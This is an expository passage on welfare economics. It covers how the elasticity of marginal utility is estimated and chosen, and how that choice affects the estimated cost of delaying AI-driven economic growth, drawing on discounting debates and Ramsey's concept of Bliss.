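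| γ | Growth of 10%: share of accelerated path | Growth of 10%: share of ordinary path | Hundredfold jump: share of rich path | Hundredfold jump: share of ordinary path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8% | 7.7% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | About 8% | 2.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
| 3 | About 8% | 2.1% | 94% | 1.2% |

As γ rises, the loss from delaying the jump becomes a smaller share of consumption on the ordinary path and a larger share on the rich one. With γ at 2, someone about to receive $4 million a year would accept $1.15 million a year for life rather than spend one more year on $40,000 before the $4 million began. The $2.85 million a year given up is worth very little to a person who still has $1.15 million. The same person, living on $40,000 for all 40 years, would lose just as much utility by giving up a little under $1,000 a year.

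A year's delay is therefore equivalent to losing either 71 per cent or 2.4 per cent of consumption, depending on the path, so neither figure is meaningful unless we know which path it refers to. The ordinary path is usually the better choice, because readers can picture what a few per cent of a familiar income would buy. With logarithmic utility the choice makes no difference, since losing a given percentage of consumption lowers utility by the same amount at any income.

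### How far the comparison with recessions goes

Expressing losses as a share of consumption lets us compare a delay with other losses, provided we use the same γ and path for both. As a share of consumption on the ordinary path, the welfare loss from delaying 10 per cent growth by one year is about 150 times the loss from US business cycles if γ is 1, 25 times if γ is 2, and 14 times if γ is 3.

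The ratio falls so fast because a higher γ increases the welfare loss from recessions, since losing a given amount hurts more than gaining it helps, but reduces the loss from a delay. An author who picks a high γ to avoid understating the loss from recessions will therefore also get a lower estimate of the loss from a delay.

Lucas's figure of 0.05 per cent does not indicate the size of the loss from a delay, because his calculation only removes variation around a trend, and a delay changes the trend. His figures for faster growth are a closer precedent. Disasters are too, because, like a delay, they can leave consumption lower for decades than it would otherwise have been. But a disaster makes people poorer than they were, and each dollar matters more at that lower level of consumption, whereas a delay only postpones a rise in their incomes.

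Countries also tend to recover part of what they lose in a disaster, but the formula for a delay assumes that the 8 per cent gap never closes. If the economy closed half of the gap after a delayed start, the loss would be smaller, by close to half if γ is 1 and the economy catches up quickly. With γ at 3 the reduction would be smaller, because more of the loss falls in the early years, before the economy has caught up.

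## Estimating the elasticity of marginal utility

In the earlier table for a sudden jump, the loss from delaying a hundredfold rise by a year is 4.6 years of present consumption if γ is 1 and 1.8 years if γ is 1.5. The loss therefore depends heavily on γ, which economists have tried to estimate in at least seven ways.

None of them measures marginal utility directly. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, reviews the main methods and argues that each needs a strong assumption, which its users do not always recognise. Most start from people's choices, but these show only which option a person prefers, not how much better it is for them. In the earlier example, four incomes $20,000 apart had utilities of 10, 16, 20 and 22. Utilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would rank the incomes the same way and predict the same choices between them,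 but marginal utility would be constant. To estimate γ from choices, a researcher has to assume how choices relate to wellbeing, and a wrong assumption biases the estimate.

### Gambles and insurance

A person with γ at 1 would accept an even chance of doubling their income for life or losing part of it, as long as the possible loss was no more than half. With γ at 2 they would risk no more than a third, and with γ at 10 no more than 7 per cent. We can therefore infer γ from the risks people take, provided that they choose whatever gives them the highest utility on average.

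Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. These studies infer risk aversion mainly from how consumption moves with the returns on shares and other assets. The 2022 working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, gives uncorrected averages of 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals. Correcting for publication bias lowers them to about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

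The bias arises because economists expect people to dislike risk. A researcher who gets a negative estimate suspects a mistake and tries another specification. An estimate that is far too high arouses less suspicion, since nobody knows the upper limit. The most precise estimates cluster around 1. If researchers published everything, the imprecise ones would scatter evenly around the true value, but they lie mostly above it.

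One common correction is to plot the estimates against their margins of error, fit a line, and read off the value at zero error. Five other, more elaborate techniques give averages from 0.4 to 1.2 for economics and from 0.6 to 11 for finance, so the direction of the bias is clearer than the true value in finance. Economic modelers have mostly ignored these estimates. They most often assume a value of 10, and many simply cite a 1985 paper by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who thought 10 a reasonable upper bound.

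Elminejad and colleagues warn that their corrected average of 1 is not an argument for logarithmic utility. They included only studies that, like Barro's, separate risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption over time, so their result describes only attitudes to risk.

Insurance data offer a simpler way to estimate γ. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who don't mind risk much leave part of their wealth uninsured. In a model by George Szpiro, the uninsured share is the insurer's markup over claims divided by γ. With a markup of 50 per cent, someone with a γ of 1 insures half their wealth, and someone with a γ of 2 insures three-quarters. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied this model to British figures for wealth, premiums and claims, and estimated γ at 2.19. But they had only about ten observations,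 and had to assume that the chance of a claim stayed constant.

Evidence from moderate risks like these may exaggerate γ. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* considers people who own something that is expensive to adjust, such as a house. After a modest fall in income they keep the house and cut only food, clothes and other flexible spending, so the loss hurts more than if they could spread it over everything. After a large fall they move, which lets them spread the loss. The paper's estimate of risk aversion over moderate changes is about ten times its estimate for large ones. A hundredfold rise in income is a large change, so the lower estimate is the relevant one for a delay.

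Hammitt makes the more basic objection that choices between gambles do not show how much better one sum of money is than another. For every gamble, there is some guaranteed sum that a person would accept in its place, so their choices amount only to a ranking of guaranteed sums. The philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler fill this gap by assuming that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, so that an even chance of 10 or 20 units of wellbeing is as good as a guaranteed 15. Someone who rejects this assumption could hold that people are cautious by temperament, even if each extra dollar did them equal good.

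### Saving and interest rates

A higher interest rate rewards people for consuming later. How far they respond depends on γ, because if marginal utility falls quickly, they gain little from adding to a future year that is already comfortable. In the standard model, consumption grows each year by

(r − ρ)/γ,

where r is the real interest rate. A one-point rise in the interest rate therefore speeds up consumption growth by 1/γ points. Economists call 1/γ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The model assumes that people can borrow and save freely at that rate, and that what they consumed last year doesn't affect how much they enjoy this year's consumption.

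Groom and Maddison used quarterly British spending from 1975 to 2011, leaving out durable goods such as cars. For each extra percentage point on the real interest rate, consumption per person grew 0.63 percentage points faster. Dividing 1 by 0.63 gives a γ of 1.58, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.99.

Publication bias affects this method too. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015) examines 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 studies. It finds that researchers discard negative and insignificant results too often, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. Because γ is the reciprocal of this elasticity, the bias makes γ look too low, whereas publication bias in estimates from risk makes it look too high.

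For people who own financial assets, Havranek's corrected average elasticity from household data is 0.3 to 0.4, which implies a γ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3. This conversion is approximate because the reciprocal of an average differs from the average of the reciprocals. Havranek also concludes that elasticities above 0.8, or values of γ below 1.25, don't fit most of the evidence. In studies that use national totals, as Groom and Maddison did, the corrected average is zero. Their γ of 1.58 may therefore be too low.

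An elasticity of zero would make γ infinite, and the loss from any delay would vanish. But people may fail to respond to interest rates because they cannot borrow, don't notice the rate, or find it hard to change their habits. These reasons have nothing to do with how much good money does them, yet they make γ look higher than it is. Hammitt adds that people may like a smooth path of consumption for its own sake, in which case their saving reflects that preference as well as how fast marginal utility falls.

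### Working hours

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, starts from how people respond to a pay rise. If wages rise by one per cent, an hour's work buys one per cent more, but the worker is also richer, which lowers the marginal utility of consumption by γ per cent. In the simplest case, where people have no other income and work does not change what consumption is worth to them, the utility they earn in an hour changes by 1 − γ per cent. A pay rise then leaves hours unchanged if γ is 1, but should make people work much less if γ is 3.

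Chetty estimates γ from two responses. The first is how much less people earn for each extra dollar of unearned income. The second is the percentage by which they raise their hours when wages rise by one per cent but they are no better off overall. For someone with no unearned income to begin with, γ is the first divided by the second. For example, if people earn 15 cents less for each unearned dollar and the second response is 0.2, γ is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

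Chetty applied the general formula to 33 sets of published estimates, including evidence from the decline in working hours over the past century. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. For γ to exceed 2, pay rises would have to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies found.

These figures are too low if working makes consumption more valuable, because people would then have a reason to keep working as they grew richer. Chetty tests for this by looking at people who lose their jobs. Their consumption falls by less than 10 per cent, and much of that fall probably reflects a lack of insurance. Even if all of it came from the link between work and consumption, the average γ would rise only to 0.97. People who work partly for status or companionship might also keep their hours up after a pay rise, which would make the estimates of γ too low.

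Hammitt's doubts about risk also apply to this method. Chetty acknowledges that data on working hours alone are consistent with many values of γ. To settle on one, he has to assume that people who might lose their jobs plan their consumption to maximise average utility.

### Income tax as equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equality of taxation means equality of sacrifice. If a government follows this rule, everyone loses the same amount of utility in tax, and its tax schedule shows how fast it thinks marginal utility falls. For a person with income Y who pays tax T,

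u(Y) − u(Y − T) = the same constant at every income.

Since the constant doesn't change with income, earning slightly more must raise both terms on the left equally. Before tax, an extra pound adds Y^(−γ). After tax, the person keeps only 1 − m of it, where m is the marginal tax rate, and each pound they keep is worth (Y − T)^(−γ). Setting the two equal gives

1 − m = ((Y − T)/Y)^γ = (1 − a)^γ,

where a is the average tax rate, T/Y. Taking logarithms,

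γ = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a).

Suppose a country exempts the first £10,000 of income and taxes the rest at 30 per cent. A person on £30,000 pays £6,000, so their average rate is 20 per cent, and γ is ln 0.7/ln 0.8, or 1.60. The same schedule gives different values of γ at other incomes.

| Income | Tax | Average rate | Marginal rate | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £3,000 | 15% | 30% | 2.19 |
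| £30,000 | £6,000 | 20% | 30% | 1.60 |
| £100,000 | £27,000 | 27% | 30% | 1.13 |

The estimate therefore depends on which taxpayers a study counts. Groom and Maddison calculated both rates for 134 bands of British earnings between 2000 and 2010, up to £1.94 million a year. Counting every band equally gave an elasticity of 1.27. Weighting each band by the number of people in it, which they prefer, gave 1.52. They included national insurance contributions, which work much like an income tax. Leaving these out raised the weighted figure to 1.63.

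Evans (2005), in *The elasticity of marginal utility of consumption*, estimated γ for 20 OECD countries. Groom and Maddison report that the estimates fall in a narrow range, from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria. The formula gives exactly 1 for a flat tax, where the marginal and average rates are equal, and more than 1 whenever the marginal rate is higher. Every progressive income tax therefore yields a γ above 1, whatever the shape of people's utility, so finding that γ exceeds 1 with this method shows only that a country taxes incomes progressively.

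Governments also have other aims, which affect the γ implied by their tax rates. The implied γ will be lower than the one a government believes in if it keeps top rates down to preserve the incentive to work, and higher if it gives extra weight to the worse off. In Britain, the implied γ for a worker on average pay fell sharply after the Second World War and then stabilised, averaging 1.45 from 1948 to 2007. Tax policy seems a more likely cause of that fall than a change in how people's well-being depended on income.

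### Spending on food and safety

Ragnar Frisch showed in 1959 how to estimate γ from the demand for a single good. People's enjoyment of the good must not depend on what else they own, and economists usually choose food. When income rises by one per cent, the marginal utility of money falls by γ per cent. This has much the same effect on food purchases as a γ per cent fall in the price of food. So γ is roughly the response of food purchases to income, divided by their response to price.

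In British data from 1964 to 2010, Groom and Maddison found that a one per cent rise in income increased food purchases by 0.39 per cent. A one per cent rise in price, with compensation for lost purchasing power, reduced them by 0.11 per cent. The ratio is about 3.7, and a small adjustment for food's share of spending lowers it to 3.5. Their full model gave 3.57, with a standard error of 2.2, so any value from 0 to almost 8 would fit the data. Evans's 2008 review, *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK*, put the figure from demand studies close to 1.5. That figure may be less informative than it looks. Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer pointed out in 1980 that the method tends to give values between 1 and 3 even when its central assumption is false.

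Hammitt describes a related approach that estimates γ from what people pay for safety. If a small increase in the chance of surviving the year does everyone equal good, people who will pay more for it must value an extra dollar less. For instance, if people with twice the income would pay twice as much, γ is 1. But richer people would also pay more because they have more comfortable lives to lose, so this approach overstates γ.

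### Asking people directly

Surveys of life satisfaction make it possible to estimate γ without inferring wellbeing from people's choices. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys from more than 50 countries, with about 212,000 responses between 1972 and 2005. They estimated the γ at which a CRRA curve best matched the relationship between household income and reported happiness, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and work. The six surveys gave values from 1.19 to 1.34, and a combined estimate of 1.26.

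Layard and colleagues had to assume that each step on a happiness scale stands for the same difference in wellbeing. If people near the top of the scale need a larger improvement to move from 8 to 9 than others need to move from 4 to 5, the curve of wellbeing against income will look flatter at high incomes than it is, and the estimate of γ will be too high. They found some sign of this, but correcting for it only lowered the estimate to 1.24.

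Two other choices limit the result. They left out the 5 per cent of people whose incomes were highest, and the 5 per cent whose incomes were lowest, for someone in their circumstances, because many of these incomes were probably wrong or temporary. They also compared people only with others in the same country and year, so their estimate measures how much happier richer people are than their poorer compatriots. It doesn't measure how happiness changes when a whole country grows richer, which is closer to what AI might do.

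In 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues simply asked over 200 experts on discounting what the right value was. Groom and Maddison report that the answers had a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1. The experts already knew much of the literature, so their answers are not independent evidence, and some may have named the value they thought society should use rather than the one that best describes people.

Giles Atkinson and colleagues put hypothetical questions to members of the public in 2009. The median elasticity implied by their answers was between 3 and 5 for questions about risk, between 2 and 3 for inequality between people, and 8.8 for inequality over time. Atkinson and colleagues described the three concepts as "siblings, not triplets". Groom and Maddison suspect that the wording of the scenarios caused some of the variation.

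### Which values the evidence supports

Groom and Maddison pooled their British estimates with the one from Layard and colleagues and got 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, and the tax estimate has such a small standard error that it gets about 85 per cent of the weight. That standard error measures how closely British tax rates follow the formula and leaves out the uncertainty about whether governments aim for equal sacrifice. Without the tax estimate, the average is 1.60, with an interval of 1.38 to 1.82.

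The table sets out the estimates, with the loss each would imply if a hundredfold rise in consumption came a year late.

| Method | Estimates of γ | What it measures | Loss, in years of present consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, corrected for publication bias | About 1 (economics); 2 to 7 (finance) | Reluctance to gamble | 4.6; 0.99 to 0.17 |
| Insurance, UK | 2.2 | Willingness to pay to avoid moderate losses | 0.84 |
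| Saving, UK | 1.6 | Willingness to shift consumption between years | 1.6 |
| Saving by asset holders, corrected for publication bias | 2.5 to 3.3 | The same | 0.67 to 0.43 |
| Working hours | 0.71 on average, or up to 0.97 with an allowance for complementarity | How far better-off people prefer leisure to more consumption | 9.7 to 4.9 |
| Income tax | 1 to 1.8 | Governments' views of fair sacrifice, mixed with other aims | 4.6 to 1.2 |
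| Food | Close to 1.5 in a review; 3.6 in a later, imprecise study | How income and prices change what people buy | 1.8; 0.39 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.2 to 1.3 | Differences in reported happiness within a country | 3.0 to 2.5 |
| Experts | Median 1, mean 1.3 | Professional opinion, part factual and part moral | 4.6; 2.5 |

The estimates from risk deserve the least weight here, because delaying riches that are certain to come involves no gamble. Studies of saving and working hours are more relevant. Saving involves choices about consumption at different dates, and working hours show how much people want further consumption as they grow richer. The two methods disagree, but correcting for their likely errors would bring their estimates closer together. Borrowing limits and habit make γ look too high in studies of saving, while status and a liking for work make it look too low in studies of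 hours. Estimates from happiness surveys, which need no theory of how people choose, fall in between.

Values from 1 to 2 therefore have the best support, and 1.5 is a reasonable central value. Little evidence supports a γ well below 1, except some of the studies of working hours. Values of 2.5 or 3 are harder to dismiss, because the evidence on saving supports them after correction for publication bias. All of this evidence comes from familiar incomes. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) published a warning that academics know little about marginal utility outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year. Applying any of these values to a hundredfold rise in income therefore means extrapolating far beyond the data.

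Errors in γ matter much more at the low end of the range than at the high end. If γ is 3 rather than 2, the loss from delaying the hundredfold jump falls by only half a year of consumption. If it is 1 rather than 1.5, the loss rises by 2.8 years. Uncertainty about γ therefore raises the expected loss. Someone who thought 1, 1.5 and 2 equally likely should expect a loss of about 2.5 years, compared with 1.8 years at the middle value.

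## Choosing γ from behaviour or from ethics

The evidence for a γ of about 1.5 comes from studies of insurance, saving, work, tax and happiness, which measure different things. Economists use γ to measure aversion to risk, reluctance to shift consumption between dates, and aversion to inequality. The CRRA formula gives all three the same value, but people's attitudes need not be equally strong. Someone may insure everything they own and save nothing, or gamble with their own money but object when a government takes risks with other people's.

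In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued for linking risk with inequality. He considered a person choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they choose. Inequality is then a personal risk, so the person's risk aversion also determines how much weight they give the poor. Critics answer that accepting a risk for oneself is different from imposing a loss on somebody else, who gets nothing in return.

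### The role depends on the question

For one person whose higher income is certain but late, the relevant γ describes their willingness to shift consumption between years. When a delay affects people with different incomes, someone has to use γ to compare their losses. Suppose the delay costs $10 to a farm labourer who earns $1,000 a year, and $1,000 to a lawyer who earns $50,000. With γ at 1, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to the labourer, so the lawyer loses twice as much wellbeing. With γ at 1.5, a dollar is worth about 350 times as much to the labourer, who then loses three and a half times as much wellbeing as the lawyer. We can't infer the right γ for this comparison from how either person saves or insures, because neither has had to trade their own wellbeing for the other's. The same problem arises between generations, where pure time preference also matters.

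Launching AI sooner at some risk of killing everyone is a gamble. How much risk of death people would accept for a higher income depends on both γ and how much they value being alive.

### Separating risk from timing

The utility functions of Epstein, Zin and Weil, which Barro used for disasters, separate risk from timing by handling them in two steps. Write α for risk aversion and keep γ for reluctance to shift consumption over time. The first step replaces an uncertain future with the certain amount that the person would accept in its place:

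CE = (average of c^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The second step combines this amount with consumption today, c₁. If two years count equally, the whole plan is worth as much as steady consumption of

V = (½c₁^(1−γ) + ½CE^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

Suppose a person consumes 1 this year and has an even chance of consuming 1 or 100 next year, depending on whether AI arrives. The uncertain year is worth as much as consuming 1.98 for certain if risk aversion, α, is 2, but only 1.26 if α is 4. With γ at 1.5, the two years together are worth as much as consuming 1.37 in both years if α is 2, or 1.12 if α is 4. If AI is certain to arrive, the person consumes 100 in the second year, and the two years are worth as much as consuming 3.31 in both. There is then no risk, so α doesn't affect the welfare lost to a delay.

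Under these functions, a person with α above γ would pay to hear news about the future early even if they could not act on it, which is an odd trait to build into public policy. If α is 1 or more, any chance of consuming nothing reduces CE to zero, so a model of human extinction cannot treat death as zero consumption.

### The Ramsey rule and double counting

Analysts who compare costs at different dates often work in money rather than utility, and need a discount rate for it. The standard formula comes from Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928:

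r = ρ + γg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption. An extra dollar at date t adds c^(−γ) to utility. If consumption grows at g from a present level of 1, this equals e^(−γgt), and pure time preference multiplies it by e^(−ρt). The future dollar is therefore worth e^(−(ρ+γg)t) of a dollar today.

With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent, r is 4 per cent, and $1,000 in 30 years is worth $301 now. Discounting for time preference alone would give $741, and the rest of the reduction comes from diminishing marginal utility.

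Anyone who discounts lost output at r has therefore already allowed for people being richer. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent, and a delay costs someone $1,000 in 23 years' time, when they consume ten times as much as today. With the same ρ and γ, r is 16 per cent and the loss is worth about $25 now. Dividing this by 10^1.5, or about 32, because the money would have gone to someone ten times richer, reduces it to 80 cents but counts diminishing marginal utility twice. An analyst can either convert each year's loss into utility and discount it at ρ, or leave it in money and discount it at r.

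British guidance illustrates the two methods. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) set a rate of 3.5 per cent for money and 1.5 per cent for health. The gap is the term γg, which the Treasury left out for health because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom, in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), propose converting health into money and then discounting it like everything else. They note that the result is practically the same if the money value of health grows by 2 per cent a year.

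The Ramsey rule works only for changes too small to affect how rich people are. Delaying a hundredfold jump in income by a year loses output equal to 99 years of present consumption. With γ at 2, that output is worth 99 at the marginal utility before the jump and 0.0099 at the marginal utility after it. The true loss is 0.99, and calculating it requires the utility function itself. Freeman and Groom similarly recommend an explicit welfare analysis for public projects that might affect the economy's growth rate, because a standard discount rate does not work for them.

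### The dispute over climate policy

The best-known argument over ρ and γ concerned climate change, where the costs of acting come now and many of the benefits a century or more later. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, chose ρ on ethical grounds. Stern held that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, and set ρ at 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With γ at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, r was 1.4 per cent. Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of consumption every year for ever, and that governments could avoid the worst of it for about 1 per cent of output a year.

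William Nordhaus replied in 2007 that Stern's values did not match people's behaviour. He set ρ at 1.5 per cent and γ at 2, so that 2 per cent growth implied a return on capital of 5.5 per cent, close to what investors were earning. In his model, the best carbon price for 2015 was about $35 a tonne of carbon with these values and about $360 with Stern's. When Nordhaus kept Stern's ρ but raised γ to nearly 3, which restored the market return, the price fell back to about $36. A near-zero ρ therefore justified drastic action only when combined with a low γ.

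Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's low ρ but objected on ethical grounds to his γ of 1, because it would require people today to make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be richer. Dasgupta illustrated this with an economy where capital earns a return r of 4 per cent and there is no technical progress. Consumption should then grow at (r − ρ)/γ, and to sustain that growth people must save a share (r − ρ)/(γr) of output. With Stern's values the share is 3.9/4, or 97.5 per cent. With γ at 3 it is about a third. Dasgupta favoured a γ between 2 and 4. Defenders of Stern, including the economist Brad DeLong, answered that technical progress makes later generations richer without extra saving, and brings the share down to a believable level. But γ greatly affected Stern's own results. When his team reran its model with γ at 2, the average loss from climate change fell from about 10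 per cent of consumption to about 3 per cent.

Martin Weitzman thought that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. Weitzman's conventional values were 2 per cent for both ρ and growth and 2 for γ, which give a discount rate r of 6 per cent. A dollar a century away is worth 25 cents now if r is 1.4 per cent, and a quarter of a cent if r is 6 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average value is about 12 cents, which corresponds to a rate of only 2.1 per cent. Weitzman also argued that the case for strong action rests mainly on a small chance of disastrous warming, which a calculation based on the most likely outcome would miss.

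The table applies these values to the earlier example of a one-year delay in switching from 2 to 10 per cent growth. It treats successive generations as one long-lived person, so θ in the growth formula equals ρ. Dasgupta's row uses Stern's growth rate to calculate r.

| Values | ρ | γ | r | Value now of a $1 million loss in a century | Loss from a year's delay of AI, in years of present consumption |
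|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $247,000 | 80 |
| Dasgupta | 0.1% | 2 to 4 | 2.7% to 5.3% | $67,000 to $5,000 | 0.79 to 0.27 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4,100 | 0.70 |
| Weitzman's conventional values | 2% | 2 | 6% | $2,500 | 0.67 |

Stern's values support sacrifices for the climate, but they also make the welfare loss from delaying AI look very large, because in both cases most of the benefits go to people in the future. The figure of 80 depends on 10 per cent growth continuing for many centuries. If growth stopped once people were a hundred times richer, the delayed path would catch up and the loss would be less than 4 years.

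### Whose preferences should count

The best argument for choosing γ from behaviour is that it respects people's own judgement. A government spends its citizens' money, and if they would not give up income today for a given gain later, officials need a good reason to make them do so. Ignoring market returns can also be wasteful. If market investments earn 5.5 per cent, a society that wants to help its descendants can do more for them through those investments than through projects that earn 1.4 per cent. An analyst who chooses γ on moral grounds can also pick the value that gives the answer they want.

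The main objection to inferring γ from behaviour is that behaviour cannot settle what people owe to others. Interest rates come from people's choices to lend and borrow. Those choices mostly show how people treat their own future, and the unborn have no part in them. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), from a research centre at the London School of Economics, argues that governments should weigh present against future generations as a social planner would, and not simply copy private investors. CETEx would set ρ at zero, and adds that market failures bias interest rates in a world affected by climate change.

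The argument from behaviour is convincing when the only question is how much a person loses because their own income rises later. For losses to the unborn or the very poor, behaviour can still help to show how useful money would be to them, but not how much their wellbeing should count.

### What governments use

HM Treasury explains that in 2003 Britain switched from a discount rate based on private-sector returns to one based on society's preferences over time. The February 2026 guidance used a rate of 3.5 per cent, the sum of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, and growth of 2 per cent multiplied by a γ of 1.

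Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate, concluded in June 2026 that γ for Britain most likely lies between 1 and 1.5. They recommended 1.25, both for discounting and for comparing people with different incomes, where the Treasury had used 1.3. At 1.25, a pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. They also lowered growth to 1.5 per cent and subtracted 0.5 points for the chance of rare economic disasters, so their Ramsey calculation was

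0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Inflation-protected government bonds were yielding about 2 per cent, so the ethical and market approaches gave nearly the same rate. Freeman and Groom chose 2 per cent and added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project.

The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the discount rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It updated its manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), on 28 October 2026. The headline rate is now 3 per cent, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). A 3 per cent rate does not by itself imply a γ of 1.25, because a γ of 1 also gives 3 per cent if growth is 1.5 per cent, time preference is 0.5 and the risk allowance is 1.

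A discount rate based on slow growth would be wrong for an AI boom. If consumption grew by 10 per cent a year, Freeman and Groom's values for γ and pure time preference would give a discount rate of 13 per cent before any adjustment for risk. Discounting AI's later output at 3 per cent would greatly overstate what people lose from a delay.

The United States changed its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations in 2023, and has since changed it back. The 2003 version of this guidance, the White House's Circular A-4, used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and the 2023 version replaced both with a default of 2 per cent, according to the National Law Review. The 2023 version also let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people, using a γ of 1.4 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At that value, a dollar counts 2.6 times as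 much for someone with half the income. Agencies still had to publish unweighted results.

The budget office rescinded this version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the guidance for federal programmes with a version from 1992. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth $372,000 now at a discount rate of 2 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent. The evidence on people's preferences did not change that much in two years, so official rates are a poor guide to the true value of γ.

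### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit of a given size matters more if the recipient is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this view in a 1991 lecture and distinguished it from a concern with equality. For a prioritarian, helping someone in misery would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

A prioritarian calculation passes each person's utility u through a second concave function before adding up the results. A common choice is u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln u when ε is 1, where ε (epsilon) sets how much priority the worse off get. In the earlier example of four incomes, raising one person's income from $20,000 to $40,000 lifts their utility from 10 to 16, while raising another's from $60,000 to $80,000 lifts theirs from 20 to 22. The first gain in utility is three times the second, but with ε at 1 it counts almost five times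 as much.

An analyst could get a similar effect by raising γ, say from 1.5 to 2, but this would distort other results. One person's loss from a one-year delay to a hundredfold rise in income would fall by almost half, although nothing about that person had changed. The Ramsey rate would also rise, so losses to richer people in the future would count for less. Keeping ε separate lets readers see which part of the result is a factual estimate and which is a moral judgement.

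A separate ε requires knowing the level of each person's utility, not only the change, so the constant that sets the utility of being dead at zero no longer cancels. It is also doubtful whether priority belongs in decisions that affect only one person. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that someone choosing a gamble for a single person should maximise that person's expected utility. Priority has a clearer place when a delay affects people who are unequally well off, and Bostrom considers it when choosing a launch date for superintelligence.

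### A procedure for choosing γ

The first step in choosing γ is to write down who loses from the delay, when they lose, and whether the outcome is certain. This identifies the role γ has to fill, and that role determines which evidence is relevant.

| Question | Role of γ | Evidence and other choices | Range to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's certain gain comes late | Shifting consumption between years | Saving, working hours and reported happiness | 1 to 2 |
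| People with different incomes lose | Comparing what a dollar does for each | The same evidence, with any priority in a separate ε | 1 to 2, with ε at 0 and 1 |
| Later generations lose | Comparing people at different dates | The same evidence, with a stated reason for ρ | 1 to 2, with ρ from 0 to 2% |
| Launching sooner risks catastrophe | Attitude to risk | Choices about large risks, and the value of a year of life | 1 to 4 |

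An analyst should report the result at both ends of the range for γ and in the middle. An analyst who takes γ from market returns should change ρ and γ together. If growth is 2 per cent and the return on capital is 5.5 per cent, a ρ of 1.5 per cent implies a γ of 2, and a ρ of 0.1 per cent implies a γ of 2.7.

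## Deciding whether the benefits of consumption have a ceiling

When γ is above 1, the CRRA formula caps what a person can lose from a year's delay, but the estimates of γ come from incomes already observed. Whether wellbeing really has a limit is a separate question that predates the formula.

### Ramsey's Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called the highest rate of utility that an economy could reach or approach "Bliss". People might reach Bliss at some finite level of wealth, or get ever closer without reaching it. Ramsey dismissed the possibility that utility rises without limit because he thought, without offering evidence, that economic causes alone could give people only a finite rate of enjoyment.

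Ramsey's community lives for ever and does not discount the future, so its total utility is infinite on any good path. To compare paths, he added up how far each one falls short of Bliss over all time:

cost of a path = ∫ (B − U(t)) dt,

where B is Bliss and U(t) is the rate of utility at date t. If the whole path starts D years late, people spend D more years at their present utility, U₀, and the rest of the path is the same as before. The delay therefore adds D × (B − U₀) to the cost. Neither the wealth waiting at the end nor the speed of the approach affects this figure, except through B.

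In Ramsey's illustration, a family has a utility of 3 if it spends £200 a year and reaches Bliss, a utility of 8, at £5,000 a year. If Bliss is delayed by a year, the family loses 5 units. An extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit to someone spending £200, so the loss is £300, or one and a half years of present consumption. A CRRA curve gives the same loss if γ is about 1.7, since the shortfall from its ceiling is 1/(γ−1) years of present consumption. The earlier growth formula also reduces to 1/(γ−1) at every speed of growth if there is no discounting and no growth during the wait.

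John Maynard Keynes suggested this way of thinking about postponement to Ramsey, as a shortcut to the rule for saving. Ramsey warned that the shortcut fails once people discount the future. It also requires the level of Bliss to be fixed, and he noted that inventions might raise it.

### What Keynes expected

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours have. Keynes thought people might soon satisfy these, in the sense that they would rather put further effort into something other than getting richer. Relative needs are needs to feel superior to others, and they may be insatiable because the standard rises as everyone else gets richer.

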